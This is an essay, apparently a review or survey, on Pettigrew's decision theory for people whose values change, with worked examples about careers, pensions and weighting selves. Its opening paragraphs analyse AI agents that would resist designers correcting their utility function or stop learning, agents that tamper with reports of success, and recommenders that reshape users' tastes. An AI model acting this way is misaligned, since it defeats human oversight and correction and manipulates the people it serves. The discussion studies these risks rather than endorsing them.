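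According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the agent's initial policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it actually adopts will also choose optimal actions by that function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as ones that speed up its calculations. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and that the agent's beliefs about the world and its utilities depend only on its outward actions and observations, not on which modifications it has made. The model doesn't cover someone else changing the agent's utility function, and the theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board to get false reports of victory.

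People often violate the assumption about utilities. Giang, for example, wants to value frivolity more, so she cares which utility function she has, not just what it leads her to do. The theorem doesn't show that she would be wrong to change, or that the decision-time rule is the rational one. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they say that the realistic agent's success by this measure is "nearly tautological". If we measured performance by the function the agent had at each later step, the hedonistic agent would do best.

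There is a strong case for measuring by the original function when a designer has chosen it well and wants a machine to keep to it. But if the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent starts with a provisional function that is meant to change as it learns what people value, it will have a reason to stop learning. The hedonistic total depends on the model's assumption that all utility functions share a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a function that assigns 1 to every outcome counts as complete success, even though it ranks outcomes the same way as a function that assigns 0 to every outcome.

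A related problem arises when a system can change the wants of the person it serves. A video recommender, for instance, could raise a viewer's later ratings by giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for such systems, including one that scores each moment by the user's values at that moment and one that scores everything by the user's initial values. The paper found that each of the eight either tended to cause influence the user might not want or was too cautious to be of much use.

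## How can the utilities of several selves be combined?

Someone who doesn't want either her present values or her later ones to decide alone has to combine them. Pettigrew proposes doing this in two steps. For each way things might turn out, she takes a weighted sum of the utilities that her past, present and future selves give it, with weights that add up to 1. She then takes the expectation of these sums, using her present credences:

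V(a) = Σₛ P₀(s given a) × Σᵢ αᵢ,ₛ × Uᵢ,ₛ(a and s)

Each state s includes her own values, as under the effect-time rule. Uᵢ,ₛ is the utility function she has at time i if s is the actual state, and αᵢ,ₛ is its weight. The weighted sum of these local utilities is her decision-making utility for the outcome.

Suppose Aneri gives her later self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same, so both selves give it 7 and the total is 7. If she joins the police, the total is 3(1 − w) + 8w, or 3 + 5w, which is more than 7 only if w is greater than 0.8. With equal weights, police work totals 5.5, so she should take the conservation job. Past selves don't change the 0.8 threshold if they valued the two jobs as she does now.

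Pettigrew puts numbers on Aneri's case when he illustrates the rule, and they favour police work much more. Conservation scores 5 throughout, while police work scores 3 now and 10 later, so the police officer needs a weight of only 2/7. These numbers don't fit well with his description, in which police work would suit the later Aneri only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her today.

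Aneri may also doubt that police work would change her values. Suppose her credence that it would is 0.7, and she gives her later self a weight of 0.9. Police work is worth 7.5 if her values change and 3 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.15. She should still choose conservation, even though her later self has nearly all the weight. She should choose the police only if her credence that her values would change is above 8/9.

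### Who gets to score an outcome

The police officer's rating of 4 for the conservation job doesn't appear in any of these totals. Under Pettigrew's rule, only selves who exist in an outcome score it, and Aneri's police officer self doesn't exist if Aneri takes the conservation job.

Suppose we let every possible self score every outcome. If the three rows of Aneri's table get equal weight, conservation averages 6 and police work about 4.7. Now suppose a military academy also offers her a place. She does not want to go, but if she went, she would come to give police work 20 and conservation 0. Adding this fourth self changes the averages to 4.5 for conservation and 8.5 for police work. Aneri would then have to join the police because of the scores she would give after attending the academy, even though she will never attend it.

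Pettigrew's rule avoids this, but it has different groups of selves score different outcomes. A choice can therefore still score well because it creates a self who is easy to please. The clinic's pill would make Aneri's later self give any job 10. If her present self gives a life on the pill 2, the total is 2 + 8w, which is more than 7 when w is above 5/8. Her present distaste for the pill counts against taking it, which it didn't under the effect-time rule, but the later self's score can still outweigh it if w is large enough.

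### Combining rankings

A person could combine her selves' rankings of the options instead of their utilities. This seems easier because rankings don't need a common scale, but a majority vote among the selves may not produce a winner. Suppose she ranks three places to live in the order city, coast, village at twenty-five; coast, village, city at forty-five; and village, city, coast at sixty-five. Then the city beats the coast, the coast beats the village and the village beats the city, each by two selves to one.

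The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other methods face trouble too. We want a method that turns any set of individual rankings into one combined ranking, which covers every pair of options and doesn't go round in a circle. Arrow considered three further conditions:

- *Weak Pareto*: if every individual prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- *No Dictator*: no individual's ranking is guaranteed to be the combined ranking.
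- *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*: the combined order of two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.

When there are at least three options, no method can meet all three conditions. The theorem applies to one person's selves just as it does to voters.

The decision-time rule escapes the theorem by making the present self a dictator. Pettigrew objects that such a self would never let a person break free of her present values unless doing so served them. He finds the third condition the least plausible for selves, and points to the Borda count, which violates it. With five options, each self gives 5 points to its favourite, 4 to the next and so on, and we average the points.

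In Pettigrew's example, two people each choose among five careers, and each has a present self and two equally likely later selves. Each self of the first person ranks police officer and librarian in the same order as the corresponding self of the second. But librarian has the higher expected Borda score for the first person (4.5 to 4.25), and police officer has the higher score for the second (3.5 to 2.25). The second person's present self ranks police officer first and librarian last, with three careers in between. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to take this as a sign of a strong preference.

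Selves can't manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings, as people worry voters will in elections, because we are combining what the selves really prefer. Someone could in principle teach herself to loathe libraries so that the police option would win, but that is hard to do, and Pettigrew doesn't think it a serious objection.

The more serious problem is that the number of careers ranked between two options is a poor measure of how strongly a self prefers one to the other. One self may adore police work and barely care about the rest, while another finds all five careers almost equally attractive. Suppose one person's three selves give option A expected utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option B 1, 5 and 3. Another person's selves give A 5, 1 and 6, and B 4, 10 and 4. In both cases the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B. But the averages favour A by 7 to 3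 for the first person, and B by 6 to 4 for the second. If we know how strong the preferences are, we should use that information. Without it, Aneri has one self favouring each option and no basis for choosing between them.

### Combining expected utilities

We could average the expected utilities that the selves give each option. If every self gives option A a higher expected utility than option B, any weighted average will also be higher for A, so this method always respects unanimous preferences. Pettigrew considers this a fault, because people can agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

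He describes two people, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura assigns a utility of 3 to the biopic and −5 to the drama, and is 75% confident that the film is the biopic. Noni assigns −5 to the biopic and 3 to the drama, and is 75% confident that it is the drama. For each of them, going has an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 and staying at home has 0, so both want to go. But if we average their utilities first, both kinds of film get −1, so they should stay at home.

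The two people both want to go out only because they have conflicting beliefs about the film. If they compared notes and settled on even odds, each would expect −1 from going and neither would want to. Keeping them at home is therefore less perverse than it may seem, and the example gives a good reason to combine the attitudes behind their preferences instead of the preferences themselves.

Another of Pettigrew's examples is less convincing. Ten miners are in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. Kai is certain they are in shaft A and Leo is certain they are in shaft B, so both think blocking neither is not the best plan. If we give their views equal weight, blocking neither is the best plan, with nine expected survivors instead of the five expected from blocking either shaft. But Kai and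 Leo disagree about which plan is better than blocking neither. The example shows that we shouldn't preserve every point of agreement, but not that we may override a shared preference for one particular option over another.

Pettigrew also cites a 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin, which shows that for many sets of individual rankings, no combined ranking can both respect unanimous preferences and be consistent with maximising expected utility. In those cases, anyone who thinks combined preferences should meet the standard conditions of rationality has to drop the unanimity requirement.

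This dispute matters less for one person than for a couple, because Pettigrew's rule applies the person's present credences to every self's utilities. If the same selves exist with the same weights whatever happens, she gets the same answer whether she averages the utilities first or takes the expectations first. The two methods can disagree if she lets later selves use their own credences. The result can then also depend on how finely she describes the outcomes, which makes her preferences unstable.

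### The dominance argument for weighted averages

Even if utilities are the right thing to combine, we need a reason to take a weighted average. We could instead use the median, or the lowest utility that any self assigns. Pettigrew's argument for the weighted average starts from the idea that a combined utility function should be no further from the selves' own functions than necessary.

Aneri's present self rates conservation 7 and police work 3, while the police officer rates them 4 and 8. If we use the lower rating of each job, the combined function is 4 for conservation and 3 for police work. When we plot each pair of ratings as a point on a graph, this function is a distance of 3 from the present self and 5 from the police officer. An average with a weight of 0.6 on the present self gives conservation 5.8 and police work 5. This average is closer to both selves, at a distance of about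 2.3 from the present self and 3.5 from the police officer.

A theorem discussed by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti generalizes this. Any combined function that is not a weighted average of the selves' utility functions can be replaced by one that is closer to all of them, while any change to a weighted average moves it further from at least one.

The argument depends on how we measure distance. Pettigrew uses straight-line distance, for which we square the gap between two selves' utilities for each outcome, add the squares and take the square root. He justifies this with five conditions:

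- The distance depends only on the pairs of numbers, not on which outcomes they belong to.
- Outcomes that two selves rate equally add nothing to the distance between them.
- For a single outcome, the distance grows continuously with the gap.
- If two selves are equally far from a third on some outcomes, and one of them is closer on the rest, that one is closer overall.
- If two selves rank a pair of outcomes the same way, swapping one self's two ratings moves the selves further apart, and swaps between equal gaps move them equally far.

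Any measure that meets these conditions orders distances in the same way as the straight-line measure.

Without the last condition, we could measure the distance between two selves by adding up the gaps between their ratings. The function made from Aneri's lower ratings would still be 3 from one self and 5 from the other, but no function could be closer to both, because the two selves would be only 8 apart. The condition excludes this measure because the total can be the same whether or not the selves agree about the order. Suppose one self rates two jobs 10 and 7, and another rates them 4 and 2. The gaps add up to 6 + 5 = 11. If we swap the first self's ratings, the selves rank the jobs in opposite orders, but the gaps still add up to 3 + 8 = 11. The sum of the squared gaps rises from 61 to 73. The condition is reasonable, since it is plausible that selves who disagree about the order are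 further apart, though someone could deny that a measure of distance has to reflect this.

A bigger doubt is whether we want closeness. Someone who uses the lower rating of each job may be trying to protect whichever self would fare worse. She can agree that another function is closer to both selves and still prefer her own. Pettigrew's argument works well if combining utilities is like summarising opinions, but less well if it is like dividing benefits fairly.

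Pettigrew argues that the same reasoning supports expected utility theory. In the umbrella example, one counterpart of the walker knows that it will rain and rates taking the umbrella 6, while another knows that it won't and rates it 7. If we weight these ratings by the walker's probabilities for rain and no rain, 0.3 and 0.7, we get 6.7, which is the expected utility of taking the umbrella. But some people reject expected utility theory because they think it can be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight, so they also have a reason to reject the argument for weighted averages.

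The argument doesn't determine the weights. A weighted average can put all the weight on the present self, so someone who favours the decision-time rule can accept every premise. For Aneri, any score from 3 to 8 for police work is consistent with the argument.

### Acting only where all selves agree

A more cautious rule ranks one option above another only if every self prefers it, so it needs no weights or common scale. Behavioural welfare economists use a similar test for people whose choices conflict. They treat one option as better for a person only if she never picks the other when both are available.

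The rule leaves Aneri undecided, because her present self prefers conservation and her police officer self prefers police work. But it can still rule out other options. If every self assigns less utility to a call centre job than to either of these two, she can stop considering the call centre.

The combined ranking is then incomplete, which may not matter much. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that we don't usually blame someone choosing a film on a streaming service for having no preference between some of the options. Aneri's situation is harder because she has to answer both offers, and the rule permits either answer even if one self cares a great deal and the other hardly at all. Her selves will also all agree less often as she consults more of them.

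Agreement can also mislead when the choice determines which later self will exist. In the earlier example of the two stories, unanimity among the reader's possible later selves favours the story about the group, while Pettigrew's rule favours the one about the pair as long as those selves have most of the weight. Bykvist calls this unanimity principle Dominance, and his objections apply here too. The unanimity rule is safer when the same selves will exist whatever the person chooses.

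### Why the selves need a common scale

Aneri's totals are meaningful only if her selves share a scale. Doubling the police officer's ratings, from 4 and 8 to 8 and 16, doesn't change her preferences, but it raises the total for police work to 3(1 − w) + 16w, or 3 + 13w. The weight police work needs to win falls from 0.8 to 4/13, or about 0.31. With equal weights, it scores 9.5 and beats conservation, which reverses the recommendation.

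Moving the zero can have the same effect. If we add 4 to both of the police officer's ratings instead of doubling them, police work scores 7.5 at equal weights and wins again.

Sometimes we need to match only the unit of the selves' utilities, not the zero. *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* describes someone who at twenty feels lucky to have a job with frequent travel, but at forty strongly prefers to travel only occasionally. If this change will come whichever job she takes, the same later self scores every job. Adding 10 to all that self's utilities raises every total by the same amount, so the best job stays the same. In Aneri's case, the police officer scores only police work, so we need to match both the unit and the zero.

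The problem comes from how we measure strength of desire. In a method due to Frank Ramsey, and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we assign a number to a person's worst outcome and a higher number to her best, say 0 and 10. We then look for a gamble between the two that she finds as good as the outcome we want to measure. If Aneri is indifferent between a guaranteed conservation job and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the job gets a 7. This lets us compare gaps within one self's values, but the choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, and we could have used 0 and 20 instead.

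Pettigrew thinks there is still a real quantity to compare. Stronger desires tend to cause stronger hope and disappointment, and people take bigger risks to satisfy them. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi's example of someone who risks his life escaping a despotic government to go to university, which is good evidence that he values a university education very highly. The difficulty is finding out whether two selves want something equally strongly.

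### Ways of finding a common scale

Harsanyi suggested using *empathetic preferences*. We can ask Aneri whether she would rather be Ben in one situation, with Ben's tastes, or Camille in another, with Camille's. If she can answer such questions, including questions about gambles, her answers put Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. She could try to compare her own selves in the same way. But Pettigrew doubts that he could judge whether it would be worse to be himself now and lose his job or to be a parent whose child has lost their job. L. A. Paul argues that people can't empathise in this way with their selves after a transformative experience, and those are the selves we most need to compare.

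The *zero-one rule* gives every self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. One problem is that a person can then change her utilities just by imagining a new best or worst outcome. Suppose that on some fixed scale a man's worst outcome is −10, his best is 10 and a lemon ice cream is 5. The ice cream gets 0.75 on the zero-one scale. If he then thinks of a horror worth −30, the ice cream rises to 0.875, although he doesn't want it any more than before. When applied to two selves, the rule would also assume that the most committed self and the most indifferent one care equally about getting their favourite outcome.

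Jacob Ross suggested another method for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. If two theories agree about the value of two outcomes, and neither ranks them as equally good, we can use those outcomes as fixed points to match the theories' scales. We might try this with Aneri's selves, since joining the police presumably wouldn't change how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream.

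But Pettigrew shows that these don't give us fixed points. A full description of an outcome includes Aneri's career as well as her dessert. Suppose that chocolate adds 1 to the utility of any outcome, and that Aneri now thinks each career equally likely. Her present utility for eating chocolate is 0.5 × (7 + 1) + 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 6. Her future self as a police officer knows what her career is, so her utility for eating chocolate is 8 + 1 = 9. The two selves assign different utilities to eating chocolate even though they like it equally.

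The difference in utility between having chocolate and having vanilla, with everything else the same, may stay fixed. This matches the units of the two scales but not their zeros, so it would be enough for the traveller's case but not for Aneri's.

Pettigrew's own proposal, the *matching intervals* solution, compares a change in value over time with a gap in value at one time. Suppose that Aneri's present scale gives a job as a park ranger 8, conservation work 7, a desk job 4 and police work 3. She judges that the value of police work would rise by the gap she now sees between the ranger's job and police work, which is 5, from 3 to 8. She also judges that the value of conservation work would fall by the gap she now sees between it and the desk job, which is 3, from 7 to 4. These two new values fix the zero and the unit of the police officer's scale.

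The method requires people only to compare differences in value, which Pettigrew considers reasonable to expect of them. These comparisons are easier than judging the absolute strength of a desire, but someone who doubts that strengths of desire can be compared across time will doubt them too. Aneri must already be able to compare her present and future selves to say that police work would gain as much value for her as the difference in value between two jobs today. So the method turns such comparisons into numbers, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are meaningful.

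To compare her values with her old ones, the police officer would also have to rely on her memory of how strongly she used to want things, which may be wrong. If she remembered all her old desires as half as strong as they were, their order and relative strengths would seem unchanged, so she couldn't detect the error by comparing her memories with each other. Old diaries, friends and the risks she once took would provide some check. Aneri has even less evidence when she chooses, because she has to predict a comparison that nobody has yet made.

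Aneri may not need to be very precise, though. Police work scores higher if w times the rise in its value is greater than 4, the gap she now sees between the two jobs. With equal weights, its value would have to rise by more than twice that gap, but in the original figures it rises by only one and a quarter times as much. If she is confident that the rise would be well below twice the gap, she can choose conservation without working out the police officer's scale exactly.

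### Are a person's selves a group?

In his 2021 essay, Pettigrew says that he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective, an aggregate of different selves". This lets him use methods designed for groups. But unlike the members of most groups, a person's selves never meet, and they can't bargain or vote. The self who chooses also helps to decide who the other selves will be, whereas social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' preferences or judgements, usually starts with a fixed set of people.

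Pettigrew recognises this last difference, so his rule gives each state its own list of selves. He can also reply that we combine judgements in other cases where nobody meets or votes. For example, someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct may weigh up the recommendations of several theories. A weighted average requires several sets of attitudes and a common scale, but the attitudes don't have to belong to people who can decide together.

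This answers the formal worry, but it doesn't give a person a reason to combine her selves' values. We combine citizens' preferences because each citizen has a claim to be heard, and we weigh up moral theories because any of them might be true. Pettigrew can't appeal to the second reason, since he doesn't think that Aneri's values are guesses at one correct utility function. He needs a reason closer to the first, namely that the police officer has a claim on Aneri's decision because she will have to live with it. Aneri could accept that claim and still think it weaker than her own, or think that it weakens the more the police officer differs from her.

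## How much weight should each self get?

The police officer may have a claim on Aneri's decision, but Pettigrew's rule doesn't determine how strong that claim is. The rule also allows claims from past selves, which look easier to dismiss because those selves won't have to live with the result.

### Values a person has given up

Two weeks after Blandine switches from music to particle physics, friends ask her to join a new band and, on the same day, a university offers her a place to study physics. Parfit and Hare discuss similar cases from their own lives. Parfit asks whether his old desire to be a poet gives him a reason to write poems now. Hare wanted to drive trains as a small boy, and he imagines getting a job offer as a train driver just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

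The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. On this view, every past self gets a weight of zero. Hare's example makes the view very plausible, because if his boyhood wish contained any insight, he has had years to take it into account. But we can't say that every past desire lapses. Parfit's desire to be a poet was not conditional on his continuing to want it, so losing the desire neither satisfied nor cancelled it.

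Brandt considered a harder case, which he credited to Parfit and James Griffin and which Pettigrew describes in more detail. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past selves count for nothing, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and that he may ignore it, but if his past and present values both get zero weight, he has no basis for deciding.

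Pettigrew thinks that Bill still holds his atheist values but is too terrified to act on them, just as an anxious traveller may avoid flying although she believes a crash is very unlikely. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, who converts in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* while in good health and is fatally injured on the way home. Few of us would object if she called a priest. So Bill's case doesn't show that values still count after a person has really given them up.

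### What does a person owe her past selves?

Pettigrew's own argument against Brandt starts with an example in which one person owes something to another. Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling. Later, her grandmother gave up time for painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Her grandmother has died, and Roshni knows she wanted her to go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going. Pettigrew thinks Roshni could reasonably let her grandmother's wish outweigh her own slight preference, and that this would benefit her grandmother even now.

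Blandine's past selves also made sacrifices. They practised and studied while their school friends went out, and the studying helped her win the physics place. Pettigrew concludes that someone who has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifice must give that self's preferences some weight. The minimum weight rises with the size of the sacrifice, and the duty is weaker if the person could not have refused the benefit.

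Suppose that Blandine's present and future selves rate physics 8 and the band 4, while her past selves rate them 3 and 9. The band wins only if her past selves together get more than 40% of the weight. A modest obligation to her past selves would therefore not change her decision, though a similar obligation could settle a close one like Roshni's.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that nobody may throw books into other people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that we can have obligations that nobody may force us to meet. This answers the worry about coercion, but the comparison with debts has other weaknesses. Unlike a creditor, the younger Blandine cannot cancel the obligation or accept something else instead, so the only way to meet it is to give weight to her taste in careers.

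Roshni's grandmother also kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves kept its values for as long as it existed. This makes her past selves much like other people. But then her parents and teachers, who also made sacrifices for her, have the same kind of claim, so her past selves have no special standing.

The definition of a sacrifice causes a further difficulty. To prevent people from gaining influence over others by doing them favours, Pettigrew counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any if her intentions were fulfilled. If the young Blandine practised to become a musician, she was making an investment rather than a sacrifice, and her older self owes her nothing. Pettigrew suggests that she may have worked to give her older self a good range of choices. That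 would be a sacrifice, but by choosing physics Blandine would be using the freedom her younger self wanted her to have.

The argument for a duty is therefore weak. The claim that Blandine *may* give her old values some weight out of gratitude is easier to accept, and it is enough to show that Brandt's rule is too strict.

### Hindsight and patience

Blandine's later selves will look back on what she does now and have opinions about it. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, argue that such opinions matter for public investment, and that policy makers should therefore be more patient than private citizens. Governments usually discount future benefits at the market interest rate, on the theory that this respects people's own preferences. Caplin and Leahy say this practice "rests on faith, not on logic", because market choices reveal only what people prefer when they choose,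 and not what they will prefer when they look back.

In their model, people discount the past much as they discount the future. Suppose a woman of forty counts a pleasure at seventy half as much as one now. When she is seventy, she will count a pleasure at forty half as much as one at seventy. If we give the two selves equal weight, each pleasure counts for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the preference for the earlier one disappears. If the older self gets only a quarter of the weight, the pleasure at forty counts for 0.875 and the pleasure at seventy for 0.625. The later pleasure is then worth about 71% as much as the earlier one, compared with 50% if only the younger self counts.

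Hindsight would make a difference unless, at seventy, she still thought the earlier pleasure was worth twice the later one, and hardly anyone looks back like that. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, points out that if economists applied their usual standard of consistency to the past, they would have to call it irrational to care less about pleasures and pains once they are over.

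The woman of seventy is a biased judge. She wishes her younger self had saved more partly because she would now be enjoying the money. Caplin and Leahy's argument gives people a reason to be more patient only if a later self's view of earlier years should count, though even a small weight has an effect.

### Distant selves and weak connections

On Pettigrew's account, Parfit argues that a person may care less about a distant self if she is less closely connected to it, just as she may care less about a stranger's enjoyment than a close friend's. She usually shares fewer memories, beliefs, hopes and fears with her self in thirty years than with her self next week. Distance in time is not itself a reason to care less, since preferring a pleasure only because it comes sooner would be like preferring the £10 note in someone's right hand to the one in their left. Pettigrew extends the argument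 about connectedness from what a self receives to what it values, so that a weakly connected self gets less weight in the sum.

Weights of this kind don't fall at a constant rate. A person soon forgets scratching her nose, but she may remember for years a message telling her a friend's due date. Between a minute and an hour from now, she will lose many of her fleeting memories, but over the same length of time a year later, she will lose hardly any more of what she remembers today. Her connection to later selves therefore drops steeply at first and then levels off. It also depends on events, since a person is more closely connected to her self on the day after her child's birth than on the day after an ordinary Tuesday. Her weights will shift as time passes, which can leave her open to exploitation, though Pettigrew denies that it makes her irrational.

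A weak connection to a distant future self is a plausible reason to be less devoted to that self's projects, but a worse reason to neglect its basic welfare. A young smoker may feel hardly any connection to the seventy-year-old whose lungs he is damaging, but we don't think people may injure strangers because they feel no connection to them.

### Equal weights

The case for equal weights starts from temporal neutrality, the view that the date of a benefit doesn't matter in itself. Callender lists Brink and Meghan Sullivan among the many philosophers who consider it irrational to discount the future. He also lists Parfit. This is consistent with the argument from connectedness, which doesn't discount for time itself.

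Sidgwick held that the future matters neither less nor more than the present. His principle is about a person's good, but we can extend it to her values. If a toothache matters equally whenever it occurs, it is hard to see why an opinion should count for more or less depending on when she holds it. Every self is the present one at some time, so being present now gives a self no special authority. Equal weights also stay the same as she ages, so they give her no reason to reverse her plans.

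Like the effect-time rule, this extension needs more than neutrality about when good things happen. It also has odd results late in life. Suppose a woman changes her values at seventy and expects to live to eighty. If we count one self for each year from the age of twenty, fifty of her sixty selves hold the old values. Unless her new preferences are much stronger than the old ones, she should, under equal weights, spend her last decade on things she no longer cares about. She could leave out her past selves, but then she would no longer be neutral between times.

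One of Pettigrew's two objections to equal weights is that they can alienate a person from her decisions. If she has to count a self fifty years away as much as her present one, the resulting choice may seem to have little to do with her. He thinks this means reason can't require equal weights, though it can still allow them. A neutralist might answer that people often feel detached from good advice about their old age and should follow it anyway.

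His other objection, which he calls the Stoic objection, is more serious. Equal weights can reward a person for changing her values to suit a bad situation. For example, someone in an oppressive society might have one past, one present and one future self. If she campaigns against the oppression, each of them will rate her life 4. If she learns to approve of it, her past and present selves will rate her life 2, but her future self will rate it 9. The averages are 4 for campaigning and about 4.3 for approving, so on equal weights she should learn to approve. She could avoid this result by giving no weight to morally impermissible values. But Pettigrew thinks a milder version of the problem would remain, because we also criticise people who "sell out" by giving up decent values for others that are easier to satisfy.

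### Similar values and Fernando's pension

To avoid this, Pettigrew suggests that a self may reasonably get more weight the closer its values are to the person's present ones. The person can measure closeness with the straight-line distance used in the argument for weighted averages. She should count only outcomes that she thinks are possible given her options. She can ignore, for instance, how a later self would feel about having George Eliot as prime minister.

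The proposal can determine which career Aneri should choose. Suppose she would work for forty years and her values would change after two years in the police. If we count one self per year and weight them equally, police work averages (2 × 3 + 38 × 8) / 40 = 7.75, which beats the 7 for conservation. If each self with the new values gets only a tenth of the weight of each self with the old ones, the average for police work falls to about 6.3. Police work beats conservation only if each later self gets more than about 21% of the weight of an earlier one.

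Fernando is still deciding whether to commit part of his pension to charity. Let his present self give signing 8 and not signing 4, and let his retired self, who will want the money for his children, give them 3 and 7. If the retired self has weight w and the present self has the rest, then

signing = 8(1 − w) + 3w = 8 − 5w

not signing = 4(1 − w) + 7w = 4 + 3w

Fernando should sign if w, the weight given to his retired self, is less than 0.5. Pettigrew expects the retired Fernando to get less weight than the present one, because he will share fewer of the present Fernando's memories and will disagree with him about charity. Pettigrew therefore thinks Fernando should sign.

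Connectedness alone could also give this answer, but Pettigrew sees an advantage in similarity. Suppose the retired self gets a weight of 0.4 because of fading memories. Signing then wins by 6 to 5.2. But if the retired Fernando wanted the money much more and gave not signing 15, not signing would win by 8.4 to 6. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for Fernando to give in just because his later self has become more extreme. Under the similarity proposal, the later self's weight falls as his values move further from Fernando's current ones, which Pettigrew says will keep signing ahead.

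Whether it does depends on how fast the weight falls. If the weight drops from 0.4 to only 0.3, not signing still scores higher, by 7.3 to 6.5, but if it drops to 0.15, signing scores higher. Pettigrew gives no formula that guarantees a large enough drop. A formula that did would prevent the retired Fernando from ever changing the decision, however strongly he felt, and in this case weighing his values would differ little from ignoring them.

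### Fernanda and better values

In her 2022 *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri objects to similarity weights. In the published version of the book, the retired Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets, not on his children. Burri imagines Fernanda, who must also make a binding choice today. She wants quirky portraits now but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity.

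If we swap the labels in Fernando's calculation, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits whenever her retired self gets less than half the weight. Her retired self is as distant from her as Fernando's is from him, so by Pettigrew's argument she should choose portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to choose charity, because her later values are morally better. Burri also notices that Pettigrew sometimes seems to recommend charity to Fernando for its moral merits. If we approve of Fernando's choice because its cause is good, as we partly did with the Russian nobleman, his case is weak evidence for similarity weights.

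Burri points out that Pettigrew can accept her verdict by adding to his view that morally better values deserve more weight. This wouldn't commit him to one correct utility function. He could hold that helping people in need is better than commissioning pet portraits, but that neither physics nor music is better than the other. The moral quality of values could then affect Fernanda's weights without determining Blandine's or Aneri's.

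It is less clear that moral reasons should work through the weights. Suppose Fernanda will go on preferring portraits for the rest of her life. The charity would do just as much good with her money, but none of her selves would favour giving it, so no choice of weights could lead her to give. If the good it would do is a reason to give, it seems to be a reason whatever her selves want. Moral quality is more useful for limiting the influence of bad values, as when someone is tempted to learn to approve of oppression. But a person who uses it must rely on her present moral judgement, and Fernanda may not yet see anything wrong with choosing the portraits.

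### Do nearly free weights guide anyone?

Burri objects more broadly that Pettigrew wants a theory people can use to deliberate, but the theory's rational requirements don't determine what Fernando should do. They require little more than that Fernando's weights add up to 1, so they allow both of the rules the theory was meant to improve on.

| Weight of the later self | Fernando: sign / don't sign | Aneri: conservation / police |
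|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 4 | 7 / 3 |
| 0.4 | 6 / 5.2 | 7 / 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 / 5.8 | 7 / 6 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 / 6.7 | 7 / 7.5 |
| 1 | 3 / 7 | 7 / 8 |

The top row is the decision-time rule, and the bottom row is the effect-time rule for a choice whose effects all fall in one later period. When effects are spread over many years, the effect-time rule gives each self full weight for its own year and none for other years.

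Pettigrew thinks weights can be unreasonable without being irrational. In his view, rationality hardly limits the weights, and the few firm limits he finds, such as the duty to past selves who made sacrifices, are closer to moral requirements. But a person's weights can still be more or less reasonable, depending on how she takes account of sacrifices, shared memories and shared values. He thinks decision theorists too rarely help people think this through, because they usually take a person's utilities as given.

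Burri grants that this is useful to think about and that other formal theories have the same limitation, and she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better. Standard expected utility theory, for example, doesn't specify how much the walker should mind getting wet. But the walker already minds to some degree and can try to find out how much. Fernando may not already have a weight for his retired self, in which case he has to decide on one. If he sets it by how much he happens to care about that self, he comes close to following the decision-time rule. Pettigrew can say that caring too little is unreasonable, but he then needs a standard for how much is enough, and his considerations don't supply one when they conflict.

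The theory can still make a decision easier, because Fernando doesn't need an exact weight. He only has to judge whether his retired self should get more or less than half the weight, and Aneri only has to judge whether the police officer should get more than four-fifths. These thresholds depend on how strongly the later selves will feel, which Fernando and Aneri have to predict.

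## How well can people predict the values they will have?

Aneri has to predict how much she would value police work as an officer before she has done any. The effect-time rule depends entirely on such predictions, and a weighted sum depends on them if it gives any weight to later selves. Even someone who follows the decision-time rule needs them if she cares now about whether she will be content. Psychologists and economists have tested these predictions and found that people often predict the direction of a change correctly but underestimate its size.

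### Projection bias

Someone who goes food shopping on an empty stomach tends to buy too much, because she acts as if she will be just as hungry later. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this kind of mistake *projection bias*. People who make it exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. In the model, a person's utility u depends on what she consumes, c, and on her state, s, which covers anything that affects her tastes, such as hunger, habit or mood. If she is now in state s′, she predicts that her utility from c in state s will be

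(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If it is 1, she assumes that her tastes won't change at all.

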